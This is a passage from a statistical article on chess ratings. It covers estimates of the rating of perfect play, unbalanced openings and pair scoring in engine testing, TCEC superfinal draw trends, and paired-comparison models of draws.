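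Rutman expected the curve to flatten out and so offered 5,237 as a lower bound. In the model of rare mistakes, however, the curve gets steeper near the top, because Elo gaps shrink as mistakes disappear. Without independent evidence about the curve's shape, a straight-line projection can't be relied on as either a lower or an upper bound.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of data. Laskos suspected that many of the top engines on the CCRL list were related and therefore drew with each other more often than unrelated engines would. These extra draws would make the line too steep and the estimated ceiling too low. Norm Pollock, another participant, suggested leaving out games between versions or derivatives of the same engine. Rutman's data has a further problem because it combines humans and engines, which belong to separate pools with few games connecting them.

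More recent guesses are often lower. In another TalkChess thread, *Chess is a Draw*, Graham Laight wrote that old charts of rating against draw rate had suggested a maximum well over 4,000, but that a newer result suggested around 3,700, if other tests confirmed it. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (August 2026), Friedel proposed a ceiling of about 4,000, arguing that a sufficiently strong player can always keep the game drawn. That is a good reason to expect some ceiling, but Friedel gave no calculation for putting it at 4,000. A reader replied with an estimate of 3,700 to 3,800, based on how draw rates in computer games had risen with longer time limits and higher ratings.

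Extrapolating from search depth, the number of half-moves an engine looks ahead, gives much higher numbers. In Ferreira's 2013 experiment, the engine Houdini played 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20, and each extra half-move was worth about 66 points. Extending that gain in a straight line from an estimated rating of 2894 at depth 20 gives 6,872 at depth 80 and 10,054 at depth 128. The second figure is higher only because it is based on longer games. Both figures depend on the gain per half-move never shrinking, which can't be true near a ceiling.

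### Perfect play by luck

An upper bound is easier to justify. Even a player who picks moves at random will occasionally play a perfect game. Suppose there are m moves to choose from on each of n turns, and at least one of them always preserves the draw. The random player then draws with a perfect opponent at least once in m^n games, so its expected score is at least 1/(2m^n). Since that score is tiny, the Elo formula gives

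largest possible gap ≈ 400 × (n × log10(m) + 0.30)

Rutman mentioned a rough version with 20 turns and 20 possible moves per turn, which gives a gap of at most 10,500 points. With a more realistic 40 turns and 35 moves per turn, the limit is 24,800 points.

The bound is lower for a player who avoids obviously terrible moves. If this player chooses at random among three sensible moves on each of 40 turns, and one of them always preserves the draw, the gap to perfect play is at most 7,750 points. Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, is almost certainly stronger than this imaginary player, so a perfect player should be rated below about 10,600. If games last 64 turns, the limit rises to about 15,200.

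The arithmetic is correct, but the bound is far too high to be useful. Many positions have several moves that preserve the draw, so the real chance of drawing by luck is much greater than the minimum. The calculation also uses a single Elo scale across thousands of points. No pool could measure such a gap directly, because a player rated 7,750 points lower would draw only about once in 10^19 games.

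### Regan's 25% argument

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, starts from today's engines. In the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 25% against every possible opponent. Drawing half the games and losing the other half gives exactly 25%. That score corresponds to a rating deficit of 191 Elo points, which Regan rounds to 200.

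Regan thinks the best engines are plausibly already top-class when they have two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move. If so, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, which puts the ceiling no higher than the 3800s. Allowing for uncertainty, Regan suggests a range of 3500 to 4000 for perfect play.

The definition is strict because the engine must be able to score 25% even against an opponent who knows its program in advance. This is harder than scoring 25% against a perfect player who knows nothing about the engine. If the engine always played the same move in the same position, an opponent who knew its program could find one winning game and repeat it forever, so Regan requires the engine to vary its moves a little.

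Nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent, so the premise remains a guess, though some results are consistent with it. Stockfish scored 36% in its 2017 match against AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero played in an unfamiliar way, and Stockfish 14 scored about 35% against Stockfish 17 in their ten-second games. A single opponent that reliably held a current engine below 25% under Regan's conditions would show that the engine is not top-class.

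Even if the premise is true, the 200-point limit strictly applies only to games between the two players, and ratings also depend on results against everyone else. Suppose a rival scores 75% against Stockfish and 97% against a weaker engine, while Stockfish scores 76% against that engine. If every pair plays the same number of games, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the rival about 225 points above Stockfish. The limit is therefore approximate in a real pool, although only very uneven results would exceed it by a lot.

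The starting point is uncertain as well. Another set of notes from the University at Buffalo puts chess engines at over 3600, but that number depends on the rating list and its time limits. CCRL gives engines 15 minutes for every 40 moves, much less time than Regan's argument assumes, and rating gaps shrink when engines have more time.

The table collects the main estimates.

| Method | Rating of perfect chess | Main assumption |
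|---|---|---|
| Engines' draw rates, in *Perfect play* | 4,400 | Draw rates rise in a straight line |
| Laskos's diminishing returns | 4,450 | Gains keep shrinking at the same pace |
| Human and engine draw rates, by Rutman | at least 5,237 | The two groups share one scale |
| Friedel's ceiling | about 4,000 | None calculated |
| Search depth | 6,900 to 10,100 | Every extra half-move is worth the same |
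| Sensible moves chosen by luck | below 10,600 to 15,200 | One of three sensible moves always holds the draw |
| Regan's 25% argument | 3500 to 4000 | Today's best engines are top-class |

Regan's range is the most useful of these estimates because it follows from a single assumption that a match could disprove. The draw-rate estimates depend on the shape of a curve in a region where nobody has data.

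### Grading individual moves

A strong engine can grade the dozens of decisions each player makes in a drawn game, and this can separate two players who have drawn all their games. The method works well when the grader is much stronger than the players. Edwards analysed old correspondence games with modern neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them.

Regan used two simple measures. One is the share of moves that match the engine's first choice. The other, average scaled difference (ASD), is how much worse a player's moves are than the engine's choices, by the engine's own evaluation. Regan plotted both against players' ratings and extended the lines to a perfect score, which is a 100% match rate or an average error of zero.

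The answers disagreed. The line for matching moves reached 100% at a rating above 5000, but 100% is an unreasonable target because major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths Regan used. At 75%, the line gives a rating between 3500 and 4000. For games from the second half of 2024, a straight line for average error reached zero at only 3193. A curved fit to data from January 2025 gave about 3500.

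Fast games gave a very different result. In Titled Tuesday, an online blitz tournament for titled players, the average-error line reached zero at over 4600. Regan subtracted about 600 points because people play worse at that speed and another 200 because Chess.com ratings run higher than FIDE ratings, which left about 3800. These corrections are too large for the estimate to count as strong independent support.

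Regan attributed much of the disagreement to the grader. To get through so many games, the engine analysed each position only briefly, which limited its strength to about 3100 to 3200. Regan had checked this informally with matches against a version of another engine, Toga II, which its programmer rated at about 2900. The grading engine scored over 75%, which implies a rating lead of at least 191 points. Regan concluded that the measurements are good up to about 3100, above which noise obscures them. They can therefore distinguish most human play from computer play, but any estimate above 3100 needs other evidence.

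A grader stops being useful near its own level. Suppose, for example, that it picks the wrong move as best in 2% of positions, and that its mistakes are independent of the players'. It would mark a perfect player wrong 2% of the time, and players who really err on 0.2% and 0.1% of moves would have measured error rates of 2.19% and 2.10%. To tell those two players apart at two standard errors, a tester would need about 12,000 moves from each with a perfect grader and about 180,000 with this one.

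Collecting more moves doesn't help if a player's mistakes match the grader's. A copy of the grading engine would get a perfect score, better than a truly perfect player's. Using a grader from a different family of engines reduces this risk, and giving the grader more time should let it reliably grade stronger players. The difficulty of the positions also matters, because a player whose opponents create easier positions will make fewer errors.

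Tablebases are databases that give the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, so play can be judged perfectly once a game reaches that stage. In the 32nd correspondence final, 17 games ended as tablebase draws. Players agreed to draws in 77 other games and repeated moves in another 25, so most of the draws had no such proof that the final position was level.

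### Hex, where perfect play is available

Some smaller games allow a direct comparison with perfect play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the connection game Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, where a program called MoHex plays perfectly. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so an agent's rating shows how far it is below perfect play.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's method, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved copies of them during training, for a total of 2,800 agents. On each board size, every pair of agents played 1,024 games, with each agent playing each colour in half of them, and the results determined their relative ratings. The best agents then played 128 games against MoHex to set the zero point of the ratings.

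The best agents scored about 50% against MoHex on every board. On the rising part of the curve, multiplying the computing power used for training by ten added about 500 Elo points, and doubling it was enough to win about two-thirds of games. Ratings then levelled off at zero. Each increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, raised the computing power needed for perfect play about sevenfold. On the 9×9 board, the fastest agent came within 50 points of perfect play after about three hours on a single graphics card.

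Jones could fit the rising part of the curve with a straight line, but its slope didn't show where the curve would level off. Jones got that from MoHex, so a pool without a perfect player is harder to judge. Curves from small boards predicted those for larger boards well, and the error fell quickly as Jones included more sizes. That might help with boards slightly too large for a perfect player, but chess has no comparable series of smaller versions with known ceilings.

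A match against a perfect player still has a margin of error. Over 128 games with no draws, two standard errors is about 9 percentage points, or 62 Elo points, so a 50% score shows only that an agent is probably within about 60 points of MoHex. An agent 50 points below perfect play is not very close to it when measured by how many winnable games it loses. Jones did not use the rule that lets the second player swap sides, so the first player can always win. An agent that trails MoHex by 50 points loses one in seven of the games it starts, though it could have won them all.

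Testers can get a more precise result by looking only at games in which the agent moves first. A perfect agent would win all 64 of these, so even one loss would prove that it had made a mistake. If it won all 64, its true failure rate would probably be below 4.6%, which limits its deficit to about 16 Elo points. Testers can't use the games in which it moves second to detect mistakes, because MoHex can win them whatever the agent does.

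### Which perfect player?

Even a flawless record against MoHex would show only that the agent makes no mistakes against MoHex. Another perfect player might choose different winning moves and lead the agent into harder positions. The same problem affects every estimate of the rating of perfect chess. In *Perfect play*, Uri Blass objected that such a rating is undefined unless we know the player's opponents and those opponents' own opponents. Blass added that a perfect player might usually draw with Stockfish, because it would have no reason to choose moves that lead Stockfish into mistakes.

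A tablebase covering all of chess would list every move that keeps the draw in a drawn position, but it would not rank them. A player who chose among those moves at random would never lose, but might reach cramped positions and then have to find the only moves that hold the draw. An engine would seldom have trouble drawing against such a player.

A player that chooses at random among optimal moves could have a surprisingly low rating. Suppose it draws 98% of its games against grandmasters and wins the other 2%. Its expected score is 51%, so it would be rated just 7 points above them. An imperfect engine that scores 99% against the same grandmasters would be rated about 800 points above them. The engine would have the higher rating even though it could never beat the random optimal player.

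A different optimal player could use Stockfish to choose among the moves that keep the draw. It would be just as safe and would give opponents more chances to go wrong. Suppose an engine makes a losing mistake in 2% of games against this player, but in only 0.1% of games against the random player. The player using Stockfish would be rated about 7 points above the engine, and the random player about a third of a point above it. As with the corner and centre openings in tic-tac-toe, the difference comes entirely from how hard each player makes it for the opponent to avoid mistakes.

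A player trying to score as many points as possible might give up perfect play. If it knew that a particular opponent would miss the refutation, it could set a difficult trap with a losing move. That would raise its score against this opponent and lower it against a perfect one. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela trained to play humans without its queen, is a practical example of this specialisation. It wins most of its games even against strong players who can easily beat Stockfish with the same handicap. Stockfish is still stronger in normal chess.

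Laskos answered Blass with a more specific question, asking what rating a full tablebase would earn against engines like today's, rated 3200, 3400, 3600 and so on, if it made no special effort to set them problems. Laskos expected the rating to be close to megamau's straight-line estimate of 4400. The experiment would give a definite answer if anyone could build the tablebase, but only for that pool, the time limits used and that way of choosing between equally good moves. Another way to choose between such moves is to define the perfect player as the best player of a slightly altered game, in which each move has a tiny chance of being replaced by a random one. Very few moves would then be exactly equal, and the best player would prefer positions where an accident is more likely to hurt the opponent.

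## Choosing starting positions that produce decisive games

To avoid wasting games on easy positions, chess engine testers use unbalanced openings, in which one side, almost always White, starts with an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win. From there, a single inaccuracy by White can turn a win into a draw, and one by Black can turn a draw into a loss. To keep the test fair, the engines play each opening twice with colors swapped, which is called a game pair.

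By early 2021, the top engines had little chance of beating each other unless they started from positions chosen to produce decisive games. Jeroen Noomen selects openings for the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known engine tournament. *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available* (Noomen, 2021) describes two 100-game matches between Stockfish and Leela. The engines drew every game in the match played from the normal starting position. In the other match, played from roughly balanced openings, they drew 96 games and won two each.

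Engines that choose their own openings also tend to repeat the same ones. In an earlier 100-game test by TCEC, 88% of the games fell into five of the 500 standard opening categories.

### Scoring the pair instead of the game

Suppose an opening is so good for White that White always wins. Two engines play it 100 times, each taking White in half the games, so each wins 50. If a tester treats these as 100 independent results, the standard error of an engine's score is 5 points, the same as if coin tosses had decided every game. But every pair of games with colors swapped finished 1–1 and would do so again.

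The opening's bias cancels within a pair. Let v be the amount that White's advantage adds to the expected score, and let d be the amount that engine A gains by being better than engine B. Then

A's expected score as White = 1/2 + d + v

A's expected score as Black = 1/2 + d − v

A's expected total for the pair = 1 + 2d

A pair has five possible totals: 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 or 2 points. The middle one covers both two draws and one win each. Fishtest calculates its statistics from these five outcomes, and Stockfish's documentation credits them with a substantial saving in games. A 20,000-game test by Next Chess Move (2025), a site that measures engines' progress, gives an idea of how large the saving can be. It used unbalanced openings and produced these pairs:

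| Stronger engine's points from the pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5 | 307 | 3,534 | 6,068 | 86 |

The stronger engine averaged 1.296 points per pair of games, or 64.8%, which is a lead of 106 Elo points. Individual games had a variance of 0.109, so the total of two independent games would have a variance of 0.217. The actual variance of a pair's total was 0.081, only 37% as much. Calculating the margin of error from pairs gives 2.1 Elo points, while treating the games as independent gives 3.5. A tester who ignored the pairing would need about 2.7 times as many games to get the same margin.

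The difference between the two variances also gives an estimate of the openings' bias. If the two games of a pair are otherwise independent, half the difference equals the average of v². Here that is 0.068, so v is typically about 0.26, and the favoured side could expect about 76% of the points. The independence assumption may not hold exactly. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Michel Van den Bergh found a strong correlation between the games of a pair on Fishtest, but wasn't sure whether varying bias in the openings fully explained it. The engines in these tests are usually closely related, which might also contribute to the correlation.

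### Why draws became rarer in championship finals

A TCEC final, called a superfinal, has 100 games, made up of 50 openings that each engine plays from both sides. Chessdom lists the results of every final that Stockfish has won, including these:

| Season | Ended | Runner-up | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 16 | October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
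| 20 | February 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 21 | August 2021 | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws fell by more than half over this period, even though the engines improved, which should have led to more draws. Most of the fall came from the openings, which became much more unbalanced. In season 14, one side's advantage was mainly between 0.25 and 0.65 by the engines' own evaluations, according to notes by Noomen quoted in *Opening selection for the TCEC 14 superfinal* (Vassilis, 2019). For season 28, *TCEC 28 superfinal book* (Noomen, 2025) put most openings between 0.90 and 1.10.

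These numbers aren't on exactly the same scale. Since Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, a change that made its evaluations slightly smaller. Evaluations also differ between engines. In season 20, Leela evaluated one opening at 0.43 and Stockfish evaluated it at 1.34.

Season 20 provides better evidence because the same two engines played the whole final, and Noomen had arranged the openings from least to most unbalanced. Sadler recounts in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela each won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and Leela won three, so the draw rate fell from 86% to 60%.

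Stefan Pohl, who tests engines and compiles opening sets, found an even larger effect in a more controlled comparison. In Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, the engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1 drew 91% of their games from two balanced sets and between 33% and 57% from the new unbalanced ones.

Stockfish's growing lead probably explains a smaller part of the fall in the finals' draw rate. Stockfish scored 50.5% in season 14 and 57.5% in season 28, a change of about 50 Elo points. In Pohl's *VLTC Stockfish testing* (2026), Stockfish 19 drew 65% of its games with Stockfish 18 and 58% with Stockfish 16, which was 64 Elo points weaker than Stockfish 18. Widening the gap by 64 Elo points therefore lowered the draw rate by only about 7 percentage points, while the finals' draw rate fell by 38 percentage points between seasons 14 and 28. Leela also won 21 games in season 28, up from nine in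 season 14, even though it had fallen further behind. The further drop in season 29 is harder to interpret because Stockfish faced a different opponent.

Fewer draws don't necessarily make a final more conclusive. Noomen published pair results for seasons 20 to 23, and My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) lets readers calculate them for season 28.

| Season | Pairs with two draws | Pairs with one win and one draw | Pairs with two wins |
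|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 14 | 4 |
| 21 | 26 | 22 | 2 |
| 22 | 22 | 19 | 9 |
| 23 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 28 | 10 | 23 | 17 |

When both games in a pair are decisive, each engine almost always wins one. The only exception in season 28 was a pair in which Stockfish won both games, one of them because Leela lost on time in a drawn position. Between seasons 21 and 28, draws fell from 74 to 43, but the number of pairs with a winner rose only from about 22 to 24 because most of the additional wins cancelled out.

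Noomen accepts this because the championship is also meant to entertain. He prefers two wins for White to two dull draws, although the score is 1–1 either way. TCEC's FAQ also gives a statistical reason for limiting draws, since a champion who wins three games, loses two and draws 95 may simply have been lucky. The FAQ set a target of 65% to 80% draws, but the draw rate in recent finals has been well below that.

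Stockfish's lead in Season 28 is clearer when games are counted in pairs than when they are counted singly. It won 36 games and lost 21, a lead of 15/√57, or 2.0 standard errors. It won 19 pairs and lost five, a lead of 14/√24, or 2.9 standard errors.

### How unbalanced an opening should be

Suppose that two equal engines play an opening twice, swapping colors between games, and that White wins each game with probability p and otherwise draws. One engine wins the pair when White wins exactly one of the two games, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest when p = 1/2.

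| White's chance of winning | Two draws | One win each | One engine wins the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 30% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 90% | 1% | 81% | 18% |

An opening with too little imbalance leads to pairs of draws, and one with too much leads to one win each. The best opening gives White a 50% chance of winning, which corresponds to +1.00 on Stockfish's current scale. Noomen aimed for a winning chance between 40% and 60% in season 25, and Pohl recommends a draw rate between 45% and 60%.

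Pohl built the 2024 sets from a database of human games, using only those between players rated at least 2200. After cutting each game off at six or eight moves, Pohl removed duplicate positions and those without both queens. The engine KomodoDragon then evaluated the remaining 700,000 or so positions for ten seconds each, which took about 80 days. Pohl sorted those with a large enough advantage for White into overlapping bands by the size of that advantage, so that a tester can move up a band when there are too many draws. Each step up lowers the draw rate by about 5 percentage points.

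The next table uses Pohl's results for Stockfish 16 against Torch 1. The first row combines the two balanced sets and covers 2,000 games. Each of the remaining rows covers 3,000.

| White's advantage | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7.1% | 91.4% | 1.6% | 19 |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 33.6% | 55.1% | 11.3% | 80 |
| 0.90 to 1.09 | 38.7% | 44.5% | 16.8% | 78 |
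| 1.00 to 1.19 | 43.0% | 35.2% | 21.8% | 75 |

Stockfish's lead would reach two standard errors after about 110 games from balanced openings. From the mildest unbalanced set, it would do so after about 32 games if the tester scored them singly. Scoring by pairs would reduce this to about 16 games if White won nearly all the decisive games.

Increasing the imbalance further had little effect on the rating gap. Each engine's win rate was about 10 percentage points higher in the last row than in the second, so the additional wins cancelled out. Pohl warns that draw rates below 45% reduce the rating gaps between engines. The gap in these tests did shrink from 80 points to 75, but a change that small could be due to chance.

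A set of openings can also be bad when its average draw rate looks ideal. Suppose White wins every game from half of the openings and draws every game from the other half. No pair of games ever has a winner, even though the overall draw rate is 50%. An opening is useful only if its result is uncertain for the engines playing it. Two perfect players would tie every pair from any opening, so testers have fewer useful positions as engines get stronger.

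Noomen has already had trouble finding starting positions that produce decisive games. In season 25, about half of the openings had much higher or lower evaluations than expected, and he concluded that a home computer could no longer estimate these evaluations correctly. For later seasons, collaborators with much faster machines analysed hundreds of candidates.

In the discussion that Vassilis started, Warren Smith suggested another option, which is to look for level positions where draws are unusually rare, such as those where the players castle on opposite sides. The better engine could then win both games of a pair, which is very strong evidence but rarely happens with unbalanced openings. In the Next Chess Move test, one engine won both games in only 91 of 10,000 pairs. Smith warned that using only these low-draw positions would distort the nature of chess.

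### The 2024 dispute over one-sided positions

In 2024, GitHub user PavelChess argued in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* that Stockfish's developers were using too many hopeless starting positions. PavelChess ran a match between two copies of the same Stockfish version, one limited to searching 200,000 positions per move and the other to 100,000. They played 1,000 games from the first 500 openings in one of Fishtest's sets, and the copy with the larger search won 416, lost 122 and drew 462.

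PavelChess assumed that the stronger copy won the other game in each of the 122 openings where it lost one. If so, even doubling the search wasn't enough to win the pair in about a quarter of the openings. A good change to Stockfish usually adds only 0.5 to 2 Elo points, much less than doubling the search does, so these openings would be useless for testing such a change. PavelChess suggested removing every opening where the stronger copy lost a game despite the doubled search.

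But an opening that isn't hopeless can also produce a 1–1 result by chance. Suppose that White won all the decisive games. The stronger copy then won 83% of its games as White, and the weaker copy won 24%. If all 500 openings were equally unbalanced, about 20% of pairs, or 101, would end with one win each. The match totals are therefore compatible with 122 hopeless openings or with none. Repeating the same openings several times would distinguish these cases, because a hopeless opening would give each copy one win every time.

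Removing hopeless openings would also save at most about a quarter of the games. One developer replied that they were already tracking how one-sided the positions were and might remove some later, but saw no urgent need. Another reply invited PavelChess to make an improved set and test it with Fishtest's standard procedure for comparing opening sets.

Normalized Elo is a good measure for such a comparison. Michel recommended it in a forum thread. Another member of the thread had prepared 15,083 positions in which one side had an advantage of 0.7 to 1.1 pawns, for use once more than 80% of games from balanced openings were drawn.

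### Stockfish 19 in long games

Even with long thinking times, unbalanced openings produce many wins. Pohl's results from November 2026 cover 27,000 games in which each engine had 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. Stockfish 19 played 3,000 games against each of nine opponents, including five earlier releases. White won 9,847 games (36.5%), Black won 39, and the other 17,114 (63.4%) were draws.

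White scored 68% overall, so the starting advantage was equivalent to about 132 Elo points. That is more than four times the gap between the two latest Stockfish releases. Stockfish 19 scored 54.2% against Stockfish 18, and Pohl rates them at 3905 and 3875, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Scoring by pairs would probably reduce the margin to about 6, but the 30-point gap is much too large to be luck with either margin.

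Stockfish's developers reported larger gains. The next table compares Pohl's ratings with their announcements for Stockfish 15, 17, 17.1, 18 and 19.

| Release | Compared with | Announced Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost | Gap in Pohl's long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 36 | 9 | not tested |
| 17 | 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 | 35 |
| 17.1 | 17 | up to 20 | close to 2 | 11 |
| 18 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 | 29 |
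| 19 | 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 | 30 |

The announced gains since Stockfish 17 are the highest the developers measured ("up to"), so lower numbers elsewhere are expected. Longer games also tend to shrink rating gaps. Of Pohl's gaps, only the 30 points between Stockfish 18 and 19 come from games between those two versions. The others compare two versions by their results against Stockfish 19, so they are less certain.

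The announcements' pair ratios don't measure the size of an improvement either, because they leave out level pairs, just as a wins-only rating leaves out draws. Stockfish 15 gained fewer Elo points than Stockfish 19, but its pair ratio was about three times as high. If the Elo gain and pair ratio in each announcement came from the same test, about 74% of pairs finished level in Stockfish 15's test and about 50% in Stockfish 19's.

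Pohl doesn't report pair results for Stockfish 18 and 19, but the single-game results allow a rough check of the announcement's pair ratio. From the published percentages, Stockfish 19 won about 650 games and lost 400, a ratio of 1.6. The pair ratio must be higher, because leaving out pairs with one win each removes the same number of wins from both sides. It would be about 2.1 if White won all the decisive games and the openings were equally unbalanced. It would reach 3 if 18% of pairs ended with one win each instead of the 12% expected by chance. That is plausible when some openings are much more one-sided than others, so the announcement's ratio is compatible with Pohl's results.

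### What the ratings depend on

A rating gap measured from unbalanced openings applies only to similar openings. Stockfish 16 led the same version of Torch by 19 Elo points from balanced openings and by about 80 from unbalanced ones. A tester who combined the two sets of results would get a gap somewhere in between, depending on the proportion of each. The gap also depends on whether games are scored singly or in pairs. Next Chess Move reports a lead of 106 points for its 20,000-game match when it counts individual games, and 232 when it counts each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss.

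Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because there are no realistic human ratings for engines this strong. The 3905 figure can't be compared with estimates of the rating of perfect chess, most of which rely on games from more balanced openings.

Stockfish's developers might select changes that help in unbalanced openings but hurt in balanced ones. Checking every change in both would take many more games. If a change is worth 2 Elo points from unbalanced openings and a quarter of that from balanced ones, as in the comparison with Torch, it takes about 24,000 games to detect the first gain at two standard errors and about 160,000 to detect the second.

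The overall improvement seems to carry over to balanced openings. Stockfish 17's 108-point lead over Stockfish 14 was measured from balanced openings, and Fishtest had used unbalanced ones for at least part of the time between those releases. Some individual changes may still be harmful in ordinary positions, but they can't have outweighed the useful ones. An occasional long match between releases from balanced openings would reveal a serious problem, and takes much less computation than testing every change twice.

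Unbalanced openings might also favour engines with a particular style. Vassilis argued that a large advantage helps engines that are good at tactics, so one of two equally strong engines could win a final because of the openings. The example was a King's Gambit in season 14 that Stockfish won with Black and Leela only drew. Another member replied that Leela had just won a pair in the French Defence, and doubted that 50 different openings would favour either engine overall. Using many kinds of openings reduces the effect of any one of them, but it doesn't help if an engine is worse at playing with a large advantage or disadvantage in general.

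Sadler thought season 20 revealed such a difference. Leela kept level with Stockfish in the milder openings but fell behind in the most unbalanced ones, where Stockfish was better both at winning with an advantage and at defending worse positions. The same had happened in season 19. But the evidence from season 20 is weak. Stockfish's 9–3 lead in the last 30 games is only 1.7 standard errors, and more unbalanced openings should widen the gap even if the engines' relative skills stay the same.

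Pohl (2025) looked for a difference between attack and defence by ranking 16 engines separately on their games with White and with Black. White always started with the advantage, so the White ranking measured how well the engines converted an advantage, and the Black ranking measured how well they defended against one. The top ten were in the same order in both rankings, and the only changes were among five engines within 28 rating points of each other. Pohl concluded that unbalanced openings cause no distortion compared with balanced ones.

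The result is good evidence that engines that convert well also defend well, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion, because Pohl compared only games from unbalanced openings. An engine could be unusually good at both and still be no better than its rivals at gaining an advantage from a level position. To check this, a tester would have to rank the same engines using balanced openings and compare the two rankings. Judging by the match between Stockfish and Torch, that would take about seven times as many games.

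## Modelling draws instead of counting them as half a win

Engine testers can reduce the number of draws by choosing unbalanced openings. Officials who rate human players can't choose the openings, but they can change the statistical model so that a draw has its own probability instead of counting as half a win and half a loss.

### Models with a fixed tendency to draw

Statisticians had already faced this problem in preference tests, where people often can't choose between two samples. Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties (Agresti, 1992).

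In the Rao–Kupper model, where π_i and π_j are the competitors' strengths,

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j)

P(draw) = (θ² − 1)π_iπ_j / [(π_i + θπ_j)(θπ_i + π_j)]

To calculate a competitor's probability of winning, the model multiplies the opponent's strength by θ, which is at least 1. This is like a judge who names a winner only when the difference is large enough to notice. If θ is 1, there are no draws.

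Davidson's model instead adds a term for draws to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

P(draw) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j))

Suppose A has a strength of 4 and B has a strength of 1. Equal players draw half of their games when θ is 3 in the Rao–Kupper model or ν is 2 in Davidson's model. With these values, the Rao–Kupper model gives A a 57% chance of winning (4/7), a 35% chance of drawing and an 8% chance of losing. In Davidson's model, the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 9, so A wins 4/9 of the games (44%), draws 4/9 and loses 1/9 (11%).

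Multiplying both strengths by ten changes none of these probabilities, because the tens cancel. Equal players draw with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in one model and ν/(2 + ν) in the other, whether they are beginners or champions. A tester who set ν to 38 to match experts who draw 95% of their games would also assume that equally matched beginners draw 95% of theirs.

Elo ratings have a fixed draw tendency too, although it doesn't appear in the formula. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that counting draws as half a point is equivalent to using Davidson's model with ν = 2. A competitor's chance of winning is then the square of its Elo expected score, as if each game consisted of two independent contests, each worth half a point. In the example, A's expected score is 2/3, and its chance of winning is 4/9.

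When draws are common, counting each one as half a win still gives the right score in a match, but a standard Bradley–Terry program overstates the margin of error. If equal players draw 95% of their games, the margin is about 4.5 times too wide, because the program calculates the noise as if every game had a winner. A model with its own draw probability corrects this. Chatbot leaderboards can likewise treat voters' ties as half a win or model them separately.

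Davidson's model has a drawback when only two players are being rated, because it gives the same rating gap as leaving out their draws. In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, Edwards compares a player who wins 48 games and loses 24 with one who wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. Both score 48 points out of 72, but Davidson's model makes the first player twice as strong as the opponent and the second four times as strong.

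In a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, Davidson's model always ranks the players by total points and changes only the gaps between them. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't always preserve that order. Edwards prefers to estimate the strengths first and the draw tendency afterwards, so that the draw tendency can't influence the strengths.

### Letting stronger players draw more often

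Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, drops the assumption that players of every strength are equally likely to draw. The model is easiest to understand as Davidson's with a ν that changes with the two players' average strength:

ν = e^(β0 + β1 × m)

Here m is the players' average rating minus 1500, divided by 173.7. The model has four parameters besides the players' strengths:

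- β0 sets the draw probability at an average rating of 1500.
- β1 sets how quickly draws become more likely as the average rises. If it is zero, the model becomes Davidson's.
- α0 sets the advantage of having White at an average rating of 1500.
- α1 sets how that advantage changes as the average rises.

The earlier model of rare mistakes is almost a special case of Glickman's formula, with β0 = 0 and β1 = 1. The only difference is that the formula leaves out the tiny chance that both players err. If one player errs in 1% of games and the other in 2%, their strengths are 99 and 49, and Glickman's formula gives a draw rate of 97.0%, the same as the earlier model.

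Glickman tested whether draws depend on strength using 19,453 games played from 1995 to 2007 between chess masters rated within 200 points of each other. About 39% were draws. For a given rating difference, the odds of a draw rose with the players' average rating, especially among the strongest players. The 11,802 decisive games gave only weak evidence that White's advantage also grows with average rating.

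Glickman then fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open between 2006 and 2019, which included players of very different strengths. The deviance information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, was 43,821 for the full model and 44,553 for a version with a fixed draw tendency. Statisticians usually regard a difference of two or three as meaningful, so a difference of 732 is strong evidence that stronger players draw more often.

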